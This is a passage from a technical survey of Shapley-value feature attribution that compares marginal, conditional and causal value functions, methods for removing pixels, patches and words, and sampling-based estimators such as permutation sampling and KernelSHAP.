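Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reach the marginal function from the theory of causation. They distinguish a feature of the world from the number that someone feeds into the algorithm. A person's height and weight are related, but one can change the number in the height field without touching the weight field. Statisticians write do(X_S = x_S) for setting variables by hand in this way, as opposed to observing that they have those values. Setting some of the algorithm's inputs leaves the others with their usual distribution,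 so

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\; X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function, which is why people also call it interventional. It requires only the causal knowledge that an algorithm's inputs cause its output. On this view, Lundberg and Lee should have defined SHAP with the marginal function, which they used only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional function. They note that SHAP's software for tree models had since switched to the marginal one.

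I find their account of what it means to intervene on an algorithm's inputs hard to fault.

 It does not show, however, that every explanation has to be about interventions on the inputs.

### Inputs that cannot occur

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) and Frye and colleagues instead estimate the conditional function. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) report the objection that marginal sampling evaluates the model on "impossible data points". A photograph that is half beach and half kitchen is one example. The classifier wasn't trained on such images, so its response may not be sensible, but that response still affects the heatmap.

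A fixed baseline can also produce off-distribution inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels as a dog. If black pixels replace missing ones, the explanation of a real dog photograph partly reflects this tendency. Off-distribution queries also leave marginal explanations open to manipulation, since someone can change how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs without changing its predictions on real ones.

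How much this matters depends on the model. The classifier that uses only the left eye gives sensible scores for winking faces, because its output doesn't depend on the other eye. A network that combines both eyes in a complicated way might give almost any score for them.

Conditional averages are difficult to estimate. Aas and colleagues assume that the features follow a Gaussian or related distribution, which is rarely plausible for pixels. Frye and colleagues train either a generative model to fill in missing features or a surrogate to predict the original model's output from partial inputs. The explanation then depends on a second model. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that this model's accuracy is hard to check because the true conditional averages are unknown except in simple artificial cases.

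### Kumar and colleagues' dilemma

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two functions a catch-22.

Conditional values require a distribution of the missing features for every coalition, so d features need 2^d distributions. Even if all of these are known exactly, the values depend on which redundant features one includes. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features A and B, each +1 or −1 with mean 0, and the input is (1, 1). Neither feature alone changes the expected output from 0, and together they raise it to 1, so each gets 1/2. Now add a feature C that always equals B. Under the conditional function, C can replace B in any coalition. Adding A raises the expected output to 1 unless A is added first, so A gets 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each.

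Adding C raises A's share from 1/2 to 2/3, although the model's predictions don't change. B and C together get 1/3, less than B got alone. Kumar and colleagues point out that this affects fairness audits. If B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless-looking proxy for it, two auditors can report different numbers for the same model because only one of them counted C as a player.

Marginal values avoid this problem because they give no credit to a feature that the model ignores. But they rely on running the model on inputs unlike the real data. In Kumar and colleagues' example, a model has three features, and the third is the product of the first two. If x₁ = x₂ = 2, every real input has x₃ = 4. When x₃ is missing, the marginal function fills in values such as −1 or 0.3, and the model has to extrapolate. Its outputs on these inputs may be poor evidence of how it handled the real input.

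The copied feature shows that a cleverer removal rule cannot escape the dilemma entirely. Suppose a method satisfies three conditions:

- The values sum to the output minus the average output.
- An input that the model ignores gets zero.
- Two models that agree on every input that can occur get the same values.

The first two conditions force values of 1 and 0 for the model that returns x₁, and 0 and 1 for the model that returns x₂. But the two models agree on every input that can occur, so the third condition requires the same values for both, which is a contradiction. Marginal values violate the third condition, and conditional values violate the second.

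### Questions about the model and questions about the data

Kumar and colleagues treat the dilemma as a reason to doubt Shapley values for feature importance. Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that marginal and conditional values suit different purposes. They call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data".

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" uses a bank that has to tell applicants why it refused a loan as its example of when attributions should explain the model. The researchers trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, following each ranking. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

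This result follows necessarily from the formula for marginal Shapley values. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). Setting the feature to its average lowers the log-odds by exactly that amount, so no other order can lower them faster. The experiment therefore illustrates what marginal values mean but is not independent evidence for them. It also changes one number at a time, whereas a real applicant's other features may change when their income rises.

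One experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The response was modelled with a Lasso, a linear model that tends to use only one feature from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values. If the Lasso uses the wrong gene from a group, the right one has a marginal value of zero but still receives some of the credit under conditional values.

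Chen, Janizek and colleagues also got this benefit in the same experiment by changing the model. They fitted an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, so the credit was spread over those features even with marginal values. Someone who wants to learn about genes may do better to change the model than the value function.

Conditional values can also reveal proxies. Using a health survey of 25,535 people, Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality without body mass index. Body mass index still got considerable conditional credit because it is correlated with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. An auditor could use this to see whether a model indirectly depends on an excluded feature, though the researchers acknowledge that simpler correlation checks exist.

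*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) similarly recommends marginal values for reconstructing a model's decision boundary and conditional values where impossible combinations of feature values would mislead.

Much of the dispute is about which question to answer. Nobody disputes that the classifier ignores the right eye, or that the right eye predicts the classifier's score. Whether the right eye should get credit depends on which of these facts the reader wants to know. People debugging an image classifier usually want to know which pixels it uses, so the marginal function is the better starting point for them.

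Other parts of the dispute are factual, such as which function a program computes, how erratically a given network behaves on mixed images, and how well a generative model fills in missing regions. Choosing the right question does not help if the network's scores on half-beach, half-kitchen images are close to arbitrary. Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley attribution, and ask researchers to report it with the result.

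### Attempts at a middle way

ManifoldShap, which Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) propose in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keeps the intervention but discards unrealistic inputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr]$$

Here 𝒵 is a region of realistic inputs, for example those where the data density exceeds some minimum. In the simplest case, one draws replacements as for the marginal function, discards combinations outside 𝒵 and averages the model's output over the rest. Identifying the realistic combinations usually requires a second model.

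In the copied-feature example, the values depend on the region 𝒵. If 𝒵 excludes mismatched pairs, x₁ must be 1 when x₂ = 1, and the values are 1/2 and 1/2, as with the conditional function. If 𝒵 includes them, the values are 1 and 0. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a larger region brings the values closer to the marginal ones but makes them more sensitive to unrealistic inputs.

When the dependence between features is less extreme, ManifoldShap can give results between those of marginal and conditional values. The ManifoldShap paper tested a model that returns x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.85. Across 500 cases, x₂ never ranked above x₁ with marginal values, but it did in 4% of cases with ManifoldShap and more than 30% with conditional values. The paper then changed the model to also use x₂, but only outside a region holding 99.9% of the data.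 After this change, x₂ ranked first in more than half of the cases with marginal values and in about 10% with ManifoldShap.

These figures show that ManifoldShap is less sensitive to correlation and to unrealistic inputs than the method most affected by each. They do not show that it is more accurate, because Taufiq and colleagues took the original model's marginal values as the truth. The conditional value of x₂ in this test is 0.425x₂ by definition, which exceeds x₁'s value in about 32% of cases. The altered model does use x₂ on unrealistic inputs, so its marginal values describe it correctly.

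Yeh and colleagues instead multiply the model's output by the probability density p of the input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\; x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S,\; x'_{\bar S})$$

Multiplying the model's output f by the data density p gives unrealistic inputs almost no weight, and Yeh and colleagues prove that this product is the only value function that satisfies their axioms. However, the resulting Shapley values explain the product instead of f. In an example from Taufiq and colleagues, the model is exp(x₁²/2) and the two features are independent standard normals. The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model. The product therefore depends only on x₂, so x₁ gets zero attribution although it is the only feature the model uses.

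Another approach is to stop dividing credit between dependent features. In *Shapley Sets*, Sivill and Flach (2023) group features that interact, in the model or in the data, and give each group one value. If the two eyes form a single player, it gets 1 under both the marginal and the conditional function. More generally, the two functions agree whenever the groups are independent of each other. However, the map no longer shows which eye the classifier uses. Almost every region of a photograph is also related to its surroundings, so the groups might grow until they cover most of the image.

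### Causal variants

Some researchers use knowledge of how the features affect each other. Heskes and colleagues (2020) apply the do-operation to the real features instead of the algorithm's inputs, so setting one feature also changes the features it affects. Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019) keep the conditional function but average only over orders in which causes are added before their effects. They call the results asymmetric Shapley values because the method gives up the symmetry axiom.

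For the model that returns x₁, the two methods give these values for x₁ and x₂:

| Why the features match | Heskes and colleagues | Frye and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 1 |
| Something else causes both | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The data look the same in all three rows, so we can't tell from the data which row applies. In the middle row, Frye and colleagues' method gives all the credit to a feature that the model never reads, because that feature is the original cause. In their survey, Chen and colleagues prefer marginal and conditional values in practice because causal graphs are unknown in most applications. For photographs, the last row is usually the natural one. For example, both of a person's eyes are open because the person is awake, not because one eye causes the other to be open. In this row, Heskes and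 colleagues' method reduces to the marginal function.

Causal knowledge matters more when people use attributions to learn about the world. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example where conditional values mislead even though they are true to the data. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Carbohydrates and diabetes both raise blood glucose, and 15% of patients have diabetes. In the paper's equations, a glucose reading of 129 implies a 91% chance of diabetes if carbohydrate intake was 35, but only a 0.3% chance if it was 85, because a large breakfast is enough to explain the high reading.

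Large breakfasts therefore get negative conditional values, which a reader might take to mean that they protect against diabetes. To correct this, Martin and Haufe measure how much information a feature gives about the outcome when the other features are set by hand. If the glucose level is set by hand, breakfast gives no information about diabetes, so its value is zero.

With a glucose reading of 129 and a breakfast intake of 35, the predicted probability of diabetes is 0.76 above the average. The ordinary conditional values are 0.38 each for glucose and breakfast. Martin and Haufe's method gives 0.38 to glucose and 0 to breakfast, so half of the increase goes to no feature and efficiency fails. The 0 correctly reflects that breakfast does not cause diabetes, but it does not mean that the predictor ignores breakfast. A good predictor uses breakfast to interpret the glucose reading, and marginal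 values would also give breakfast credit.

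## How pixels, patches and words are removed in practice

To compute v(S), software has to build an actual input for every coalition S. The removal operators it uses only approximate the baseline, marginal and conditional definitions. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) requires, at minimum, that v equal the model's ordinary output when every player is visible, and that v(S) otherwise depend only on the players in S. Changing a hidden pixel therefore must not change v(S).

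An operator for Shapley values also has to work when most of the input is missing. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so for an image with 196 patches, three quarters of the weight falls on coalitions with more than a quarter of the patches hidden. An operator that hides a single patch convincingly may therefore still give poor Shapley values.

### Flat colours, blur and noise

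The simplest operator paints hidden regions a single colour, which gives a baseline value function. The colour is usually black or the average colour of the training images, a mid-grey. Many classifiers subtract that average before processing an image, so their "zero" input is a grey image.

With a black fill, the black background of a brain scan gets no credit even if the model relies on it, because it already matches the fill. Painting over a region can also add misleading content. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives the example of a photograph that a classifier labels "freight car" with probability 0.83. Greying out much of the background, with the car still in view, lowers the probability to 0.003, a drop that is probably too large to come from losing the background alone.

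Blurring a hidden region fails Covert and colleagues' condition, because the blurred pixels still depend on the original ones. They note that large, smooth objects such as mountains remain visible after blurring. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire images, the classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. This is the average value of the empty coalition, in which every region is hidden, so no region gets credit for it. The Shapley values divide up only the change in probability caused by blurring, which removes mostly fine detail.

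Agarwal and Nguyen also compared operators on 1,000 photographs of birds. They outlined each bird with a segmentation model, filled the outline in four ways and ran the Inception-v3 classifier on the results.

| Fill | Images still classified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generative inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

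The blur result is clear evidence of a leak. The other three are harder to rank, because lower accuracy does not always mean better removal. Noise gives the lowest accuracy, but it leaves a bird-shaped patch of static that may simply confuse the classifier. Even a perfect conditional fill would not reduce accuracy to chance, because a pond makes a duck more likely even when the duck is hidden.

The 2021 paper *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* scored fills by whether they removed the patterns a network had responded to without adding new ones, such as a scatter of black or grey dots. Zero, average, blurred and conditionally sampled fills all scored poorly.

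### Missingness bias

Filling in removed pixels can push a classifier towards particular wrong answers. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this *missingness bias*. They removed 16 by 16 patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, painting the patches black for a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and dropping the corresponding tokens for a small vision transformer.

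When a quarter of each image was black, the ResNet's predictions were largely unrelated to the original content. When half was black, they shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which are understandable labels for a picture covered in black squares but unrelated to what remains of the photograph. The transformer's predictions stayed spread across the classes, and when a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

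This comparison changes both the network and the removal method. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues separate the two by blacking out patches for the transformer as well. The transformer still showed much less bias than the ResNet, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. So a good part of the advantage comes from the network rather than from how patches are removed. For the ResNet, average-colour and random-colour fills were about as bad as black. Blurring caused less bias, but it also removes less information.

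The bias affects heatmaps too. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The ResNet's rankings agreed barely more than random rankings would. LIME weights coalitions differently from the Shapley formula, but it uses the same kind of partly painted images, so Shapley values probably have the same problem. The transformer's rankings agreed perfectly when LIME dropped tokens, but only because dropping tokens involves no fill colour, so the agreement does not show that the rankings are right.

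### Inpainting

Classical inpainting algorithms fill a hole by extending the surrounding colours and edges inwards. SHAP offers two of them for images, Telea and Navier–Stokes, along with flat colours and blur. The inpainted fill depends only on visible pixels, so it meets Covert and colleagues' condition, and one can think of it as one crude guess at the values the conditional function would average over. Inpainting works for small gaps but smears colour across large ones. If every player is absent, the algorithm has no surrounding pixels to extend, so the empty coalition needs a separate rule.

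Generative inpainters are networks trained to complete images. Each fill is roughly one of the many samples that the conditional function averages over.

The main risk is that the inpainter restores the evidence that was meant to be removed. When Agarwal and Nguyen hid a patch of the freight car in grey, its probability fell from 0.83 to 0.39. When they filled the same patch using the inpainter DeepFill, it completed the car and the probability fell less. The smaller drop fairly reflects how little the patch adds when the rest of the image is known, but it could mislead a reader about which pixels the classifier uses.

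Inpainters can also add evidence to regions that had none. Agarwal and Nguyen took 50 bird photographs, kept only the bird and used DeepFill to fill in the background. The generated backgrounds contained feathers and beaks. DeepFill had not learned this task, but Shapley values require scores for many coalitions of this kind.

Newer image generators make more convincing fills, but they don't remove the risk. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector of harbour seals on drone photographs from Alaska. The study used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to replace the seals in 44 photographs with ice or water. The detector still reported seals in eight of the edited photographs.

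The paper gives 0.108 as the mean confidence for those eight images. That figure fits much better as an average over all 44 images, with zeros for the 36 where the detector found nothing. If so, the mean for the eight was about 0.59, not far below the 0.70 before editing, and the removal either worked completely or hardly at all. The numbers don't show whether the fills contained seal-like shapes or the detector was responding to the surroundings.

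Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also prompted the generator to replace the seals with boats. It produced a plausible boat in only 20 of the 44 images, and the detector labelled ten of those boats as seals. In a Shapley calculation, a mislabelled boat would make the real seal look unimportant, because the score would stay high after the seal was removed. Their results also varied with the random seed and the outline of the hidden region.

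Filling removed regions with an image generator is also slow. One reported rate is 50,000 Stable Diffusion images in five days on one A100 graphics processor, or about nine seconds each. At that rate, 1,000 coalitions with a single fill each would take 2.4 hours for one photograph. Faster generators would cut this time considerably, but averaging over several fills per coalition would multiply it.

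### Leaving patches out of a transformer

A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid of pixels, so a removed pixel has to be replaced with some other value. A transformer processes a set of tokens and can run on fewer of them, so software can drop the tokens for hidden patches and keep the position information of the rest.

*Attention masking* gives the same result without changing the number of tokens, which is convenient when processing many coalitions together. In each attention layer, a token i computes a score for every token j from a query vector qᵢ and a key vector kⱼ. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to 1, and the token's new representation is a weighted average over all the tokens. Masking multiplies each term by mⱼ, which is 1 for a visible patch and 0 for a hidden one:

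$$A_{ij}=\frac{m_j\,\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{h})}{\sum_{l} m_l\,\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{h})}$$

Here h is the length of the query and key vectors. In code, setting the scores of hidden tokens to a very large negative number before the softmax has the same effect.

Suppose a token gives attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three patches. Masking the third patch before the softmax changes the other two weights to 0.625 and 0.375, as if the third patch did not exist. Setting its weight to zero after the softmax would leave 0.5 and 0.3, which sum to 0.8 rather than 1. The mask has to apply in every layer, because otherwise a hidden patch could influence a visible one in an early layer and reach the output through it.

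Attention masking prevents hidden patches from influencing the output, but it does not make v(S) an expectation, conditional or otherwise. If a network was trained only on complete images, its training does not determine what it should output for 40 patches out of 196.

### Fine-tuning on partial images

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, deal with this by fine-tuning a copy of the classifier on randomly masked images. The copy is a surrogate, g, which learns to predict the original model's output f(x) from the visible patches alone:

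$$\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S)\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p_y\log\frac{p_y}{q_y}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two probability distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The number of visible patches in each training image is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 196, so the surrogate learns from nearly empty images as well as nearly complete ones.

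To see why this loss leads to the conditional value function, fix the visible part x_S. Many complete images could contain it, and the surrogate has to give the same answer for all of them. Its expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_y f_y(X)\log f_y(X)\,\Big|\,x_S\Bigr]-\sum_y \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_y(X)\mid x_S\bigr]\log g_y(x_S)$$

The surrogate does not affect the first term. The second term is smallest when g_y(x_S) equals E[f_y(X) | x_S], which is the conditional value function. If half of the images that match x_S get a dog probability of 0.9 and the other half get 0.3, the surrogate's best output is 0.6.

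This result assumes unlimited data and a surrogate flexible enough to reach the minimum. It holds for probabilities but not for log-odds, because the average of the log-odds generally differs from the log-odds of the average probability. By the same argument, a classifier trained on masked images with the true labels learns the probability of the label given the visible patches, which describes the data more than any particular model.

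Covert, Kim and Lee compared ways of removing patches on everyday photographs, bone and joint X-rays, and pet pictures. They hid random patches and measured the KL divergence between the predictions for the full and partial images. Without fine-tuning, they tried attention masking before and after the softmax, setting the patches or their embeddings (the network's internal vectors for them) to zero, and replacing the patches with ones from other images. With fine-tuning, they tried attention masking and setting patches to zero.

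Most operators did well with less than a quarter of the patches hidden. Beyond that, the ones without fine-tuning got steadily worse. The two fine-tuned models had the lowest divergence throughout and were about equal. Once a network has learned that a blank patch means "missing", it seems to make little difference whether the patch is blanked or masked.

The fine-tuned models had an advantage in this test because they were trained to minimise the same quantity it measures. The score also favours the conditional function. Filling gaps with patches from other images is closer to marginal sampling, so its higher divergence is not a failure if the goal is to estimate marginal values.

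Jain and colleagues concluded that transformers with dropped tokens do not need retraining. They counted how often the top class changed, but Shapley values depend on the class probabilities, which can change a lot while the top class stays the same. This may partly explain why Covert and colleagues found that retraining helps, but they found a similar benefit for top-class accuracy, so some disagreement remains.

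Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, argue that most of the missingness bias can be corrected without changing the network. They fit a linear map from the model's output scores on a masked input to the class it predicts for the full input. On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining, although retraining worked better on brain scans. The correction also improved SHAP and LIME rankings for the brain scans on a test that keeps only the top-ranked regions.

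Their measure of bias compares how often the model predicts each class on masked and on full inputs. Matching these frequencies is a questionable goal when little of the input is visible. With everything hidden, even a perfect conditional function gives the same answer for every input, so it always predicts the most common class and its measured bias is large.

### Deleting and replacing words

Removal looks easier in text than in images because deleting a word still leaves text. The value function is then the model's output on the shorter text, which is neither a baseline function nor an average over possible words. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) points out that the remaining text may be ill-formed.

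Deleting a word can be worse when the remaining text is well formed. Deleting "not" from "not bad film" leaves "bad film", which is a complete negative review rather than a review with one word unknown. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for models that read table rows as text, removes whole fields because removing only the "5" from "Age: 50" would leave "Age: 0". Deletion also changes the position of every later token and can change how the tokeniser splits the text. To avoid this, *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses attention masking for language models too.

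Another option is to replace removed words with a placeholder, which gives a baseline function and keeps the length of the text. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) uses the padding token, which software normally adds to make texts equally long. But models usually ignore padding during training, and *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) warns that the token's untrained embedding could lie close to that of a real word. The alternative is the mask token, which replaces the words that models such as BERT have to predict in pretraining.

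The choice of placeholder token affects the total that the Shapley values divide. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) ran a language model on inputs containing only placeholders. With 50 of them, the output was 0.08 for mask tokens and 0.69 for padding, so the Shapley values of a 50-token text would sum to 0.61 less with padding. With a single placeholder, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40 respectively, so the length of the text also affects the total. SHAP's text tool can optionally collapse a run of mask tokens into one, which shortens the input.

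Replacing words with mask tokens also causes problems. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a BERT model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of single words. Every explanation compares a word with the mask token, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data. The comparison therefore depends heavily on factors such as the random starting weights, which few readers would expect an explanation to reflect.

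Sources disagree about whether to replace words with a mask token in large language models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) does so and states that this avoids unfamiliar inputs. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports that masking causes degenerate outputs in models that generate text from left to right. The second claim is more plausible because such models do not normally learn to fill in masked words.

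*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) uses BERT to generate replacements for a word and averages the classifier's output over them, which approximates the conditional function. In the paper's examples, zeroing a word's embedding gave high scores to punctuation and the word "to", while averaging over replacements did not.

When BERT fills in a hidden word, it can restore the evidence that was removed, just as an image inpainter can. *Double Trouble* (2021) uses the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff." When "hot" is hidden, BERT puts it back, so the classifier receives almost the same sentence and the word gets almost no credit. The credit stayed near zero even after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights three times. This method hides one word at a time. Shapley values are less vulnerable to the problem because they also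 count cases where "air" and "balloons" are hidden, which leaves BERT less context for guessing "hot".

### How much the choice of word operator matters

Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two tasks, classifying the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Attention masking and mask tokens preserved accuracy best. Accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with zeroed embeddings than with mask tokens, and up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with attention masking. When BERT generated replacement tokens, accuracy was regularly more than ten points below that of the best method.

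High accuracy is a good result here, unlike in the bird test, because Agarwal and Nguyen hid the very object that the label names. Hase and colleagues hid words at random, and a model that handles missing words well should still be able to use the others. Training on partly hidden texts raised accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between operators, but lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average. As with images, what the model has learned about missing parts matters more than the symbol that marks them.

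Basu and Chakraborty illustrate the effect with a single coalition of words from the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The full text has a positive score of 0.78 and the empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" visible, the score is 0.72 if the other words are deleted and 0.61 if they are replaced with words from other reviews. Adding the other words to this coalition therefore raises the score by 0.06 under deletion and 0.17 under replacement.

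Their main experiment covered seven language models and four datasets. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention and checked how often these preserved the prediction better than random tokens did. For Llama 3.2 on a sentence-inference task, the high-attention tokens did better 86% of the time with deletion and 43% with replacement. In 5 of 28 cases, switching between deletion and replacement changed whether the attributions beat chance. Most gaps between the two operators were much smaller, with a median of 1.7 points on short texts. The attributions were the same under both operators, so these figures measure how much the operator changes coalition scores and are only indirect evidence of how much it would change Shapley values.

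Comparisons between attribution methods may be more stable across removal operators. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) repeated a benchmark of several methods using padding tokens instead of zeroed embeddings, and its own method was still best or tied for best on average in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. But both operators insert a fixed placeholder, so switching between them is a smaller change than switching from deletion to replacement with real words.

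## Estimating the values by sampling: permutations and KernelSHAP

A removal rule makes it possible to compute v(S) for any one coalition, but the Shapley formula uses the values of all coalitions, which takes 2ⁿ model calls for n players. A text of 14 tokens has 16,384 coalitions, which a small classifier can process in minutes. An image of 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ coalitions, so a computer making a billion calls per second would need more than 10⁴² years.

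### How hard the exact calculation is

Deng and Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that computing Shapley values is NP-hard in general, as *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) notes. An algorithm that computed them in time polynomial in the number of players would also lead to fast solutions for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem stays hard for neural networks even with a fixed baseline, the simplest removal rule. The proof uses voting games, in which each player has a number of votes and a coalition scores 1 if its votes reach a quota. Deciding whether a given player can ever change the result is co-NP-complete, so it probably has no fast algorithm either. A small network of sigmoid units can reproduce any such game, and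 the player's Shapley value then exceeds a known threshold exactly when the player can change the result. A fast method for computing the network's Shapley values would therefore also give a fast way to decide whether the player can change the result.

Hardness results concern the worst case, and exact Shapley values are easy to compute for some kinds of model. With a baseline or marginal value function, linear models, decision trees and sums of trees all have fast exact algorithms. With a conditional value function, the computation is NP-hard even for a single decision tree. It is also hard for ensembles that take a majority vote of their trees instead of adding up the outputs. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that for binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, the computation remains hard when depth is limited but becomes easy when width and sparsity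 are both fixed.

Exact methods for general neural networks had to go through every coalition until 2026, when *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues) tackled them in groups. The method splits the coalitions by which players are visible, then uses network verification to bound a player's marginal contribution within each group. The weighted bounds add up to a range that must contain the Shapley value, and further splitting narrows it. In the "not bad film" game, one split is enough for "not". The word adds −1 to every coalition without "bad" and 6 to every coalition with it, and each group has half the total weight, so the value is 2.5. The method can handle far more coalitions than enumeration can, but the number of groups can still grow exponentially.

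### Permutation sampling

The Shapley value is an average over all orders of the players, so a random sample of orders gives an estimate. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* traces sampling back to Mann and Shapley in 1960, while *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) credits Castro and colleagues (2009) with the first version for games in general. The algorithm is short:

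1. Draw a random order of the players.
2. Start from the empty input and reveal the players one at a time in that order, calling the model after each one.
3. Credit each player with the change in output when it joined.
4. Repeat for m orders and average each player's changes.

The empty and full inputs are the same in every order, so they are evaluated only once, with two calls. Each order then requires n − 1 more calls, which is 13 for 14 tokens and 195 for 196 patches. With a marginal value function, each of these becomes one call per background example.

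One can also sample orders separately for each player, but Chen and colleagues point out two advantages of walking through a whole order. Each output is both the score after one player joins and the score before the next one does, which halves the number of calls. The changes along an order also add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the estimates always have the right sum, whether or not the individual values are accurate.

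If a player's marginal contribution has standard deviation σ across orders, its estimate from m orders has a standard error of σ/√m, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. The game for "not bad film" has only eight coalitions and can be computed exactly, but it shows how slowly the error falls. For "not", contributions of −1 and 6 are equally common, so σ is 3.5. With 25 orders the standard error is 0.7, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 1,225 orders. "Bad" has the same σ, so about one run in five with 25 orders would give it a positive value instead of −0.5. "Film" adds nothing in any order, so a single order gives its value exactly. Any player that doesn't interact with the others adds the same amount in every order, so all the sampling error comes from interactions.

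There are also guarantees that require no knowledge of σ. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) uses training examples as players, but the mathematics is the same. If all the scores lie within a range r, its proof implies that every estimate is within ε of the true value, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

$$m \ge \frac{2r^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

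For 196 patches and a probability as the output, this bound gives about 180,000 orders, or 35 million model calls, for an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence. It usually overestimates the number of orders needed, because one patch rarely changes a probability by close to 1. But an error of 0.01 is not very strict, because the average patch's value is at most 1/196, or about 0.005.

### KernelSHAP: Shapley values as a weighted fit

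KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, starts from a different description of the same values. It approximates the game with an additive one, in which a coalition's score is v(∅) plus one number for each visible player. The numbers minimise the weighted squared error over all coalitions other than the empty and full ones:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<n}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

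The weight μ is called the Shapley kernel. Its formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, so the fit must match them exactly. In practice, the numbers are constrained to sum to v(N) − v(∅). The solution is then exactly the Shapley values. While preparing their paper, Lundberg and Lee discovered that Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent result in econometrics in 1988.

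For "not bad film", call the three values a, b and c. The constraint is a + b + c = 2. With three players, all six remaining coalitions have the same weight, 1/3, so an ordinary unweighted fit will do. The single tokens contribute squared errors of (a + 1)², (b + 4)² and c². The constraint simplifies the pairs. For example, the fitted score of "bad" and "film" together is b + c = 2 − a, while their real score is −4, so the squared error is (a − 6)². Treating the other pairs the same way gives a total of

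$$(a+1)^2+(a-6)^2+(b+4)^2+(b-3)^2+2c^2$$

Each part is smallest at an average, so a is 2.5 (halfway between −1 and 6), b is −0.5 (halfway between −4 and 3), and c is 0. These values sum to 2, as required. The word "not" adds −1 when it joins first and 6 when it joins last.

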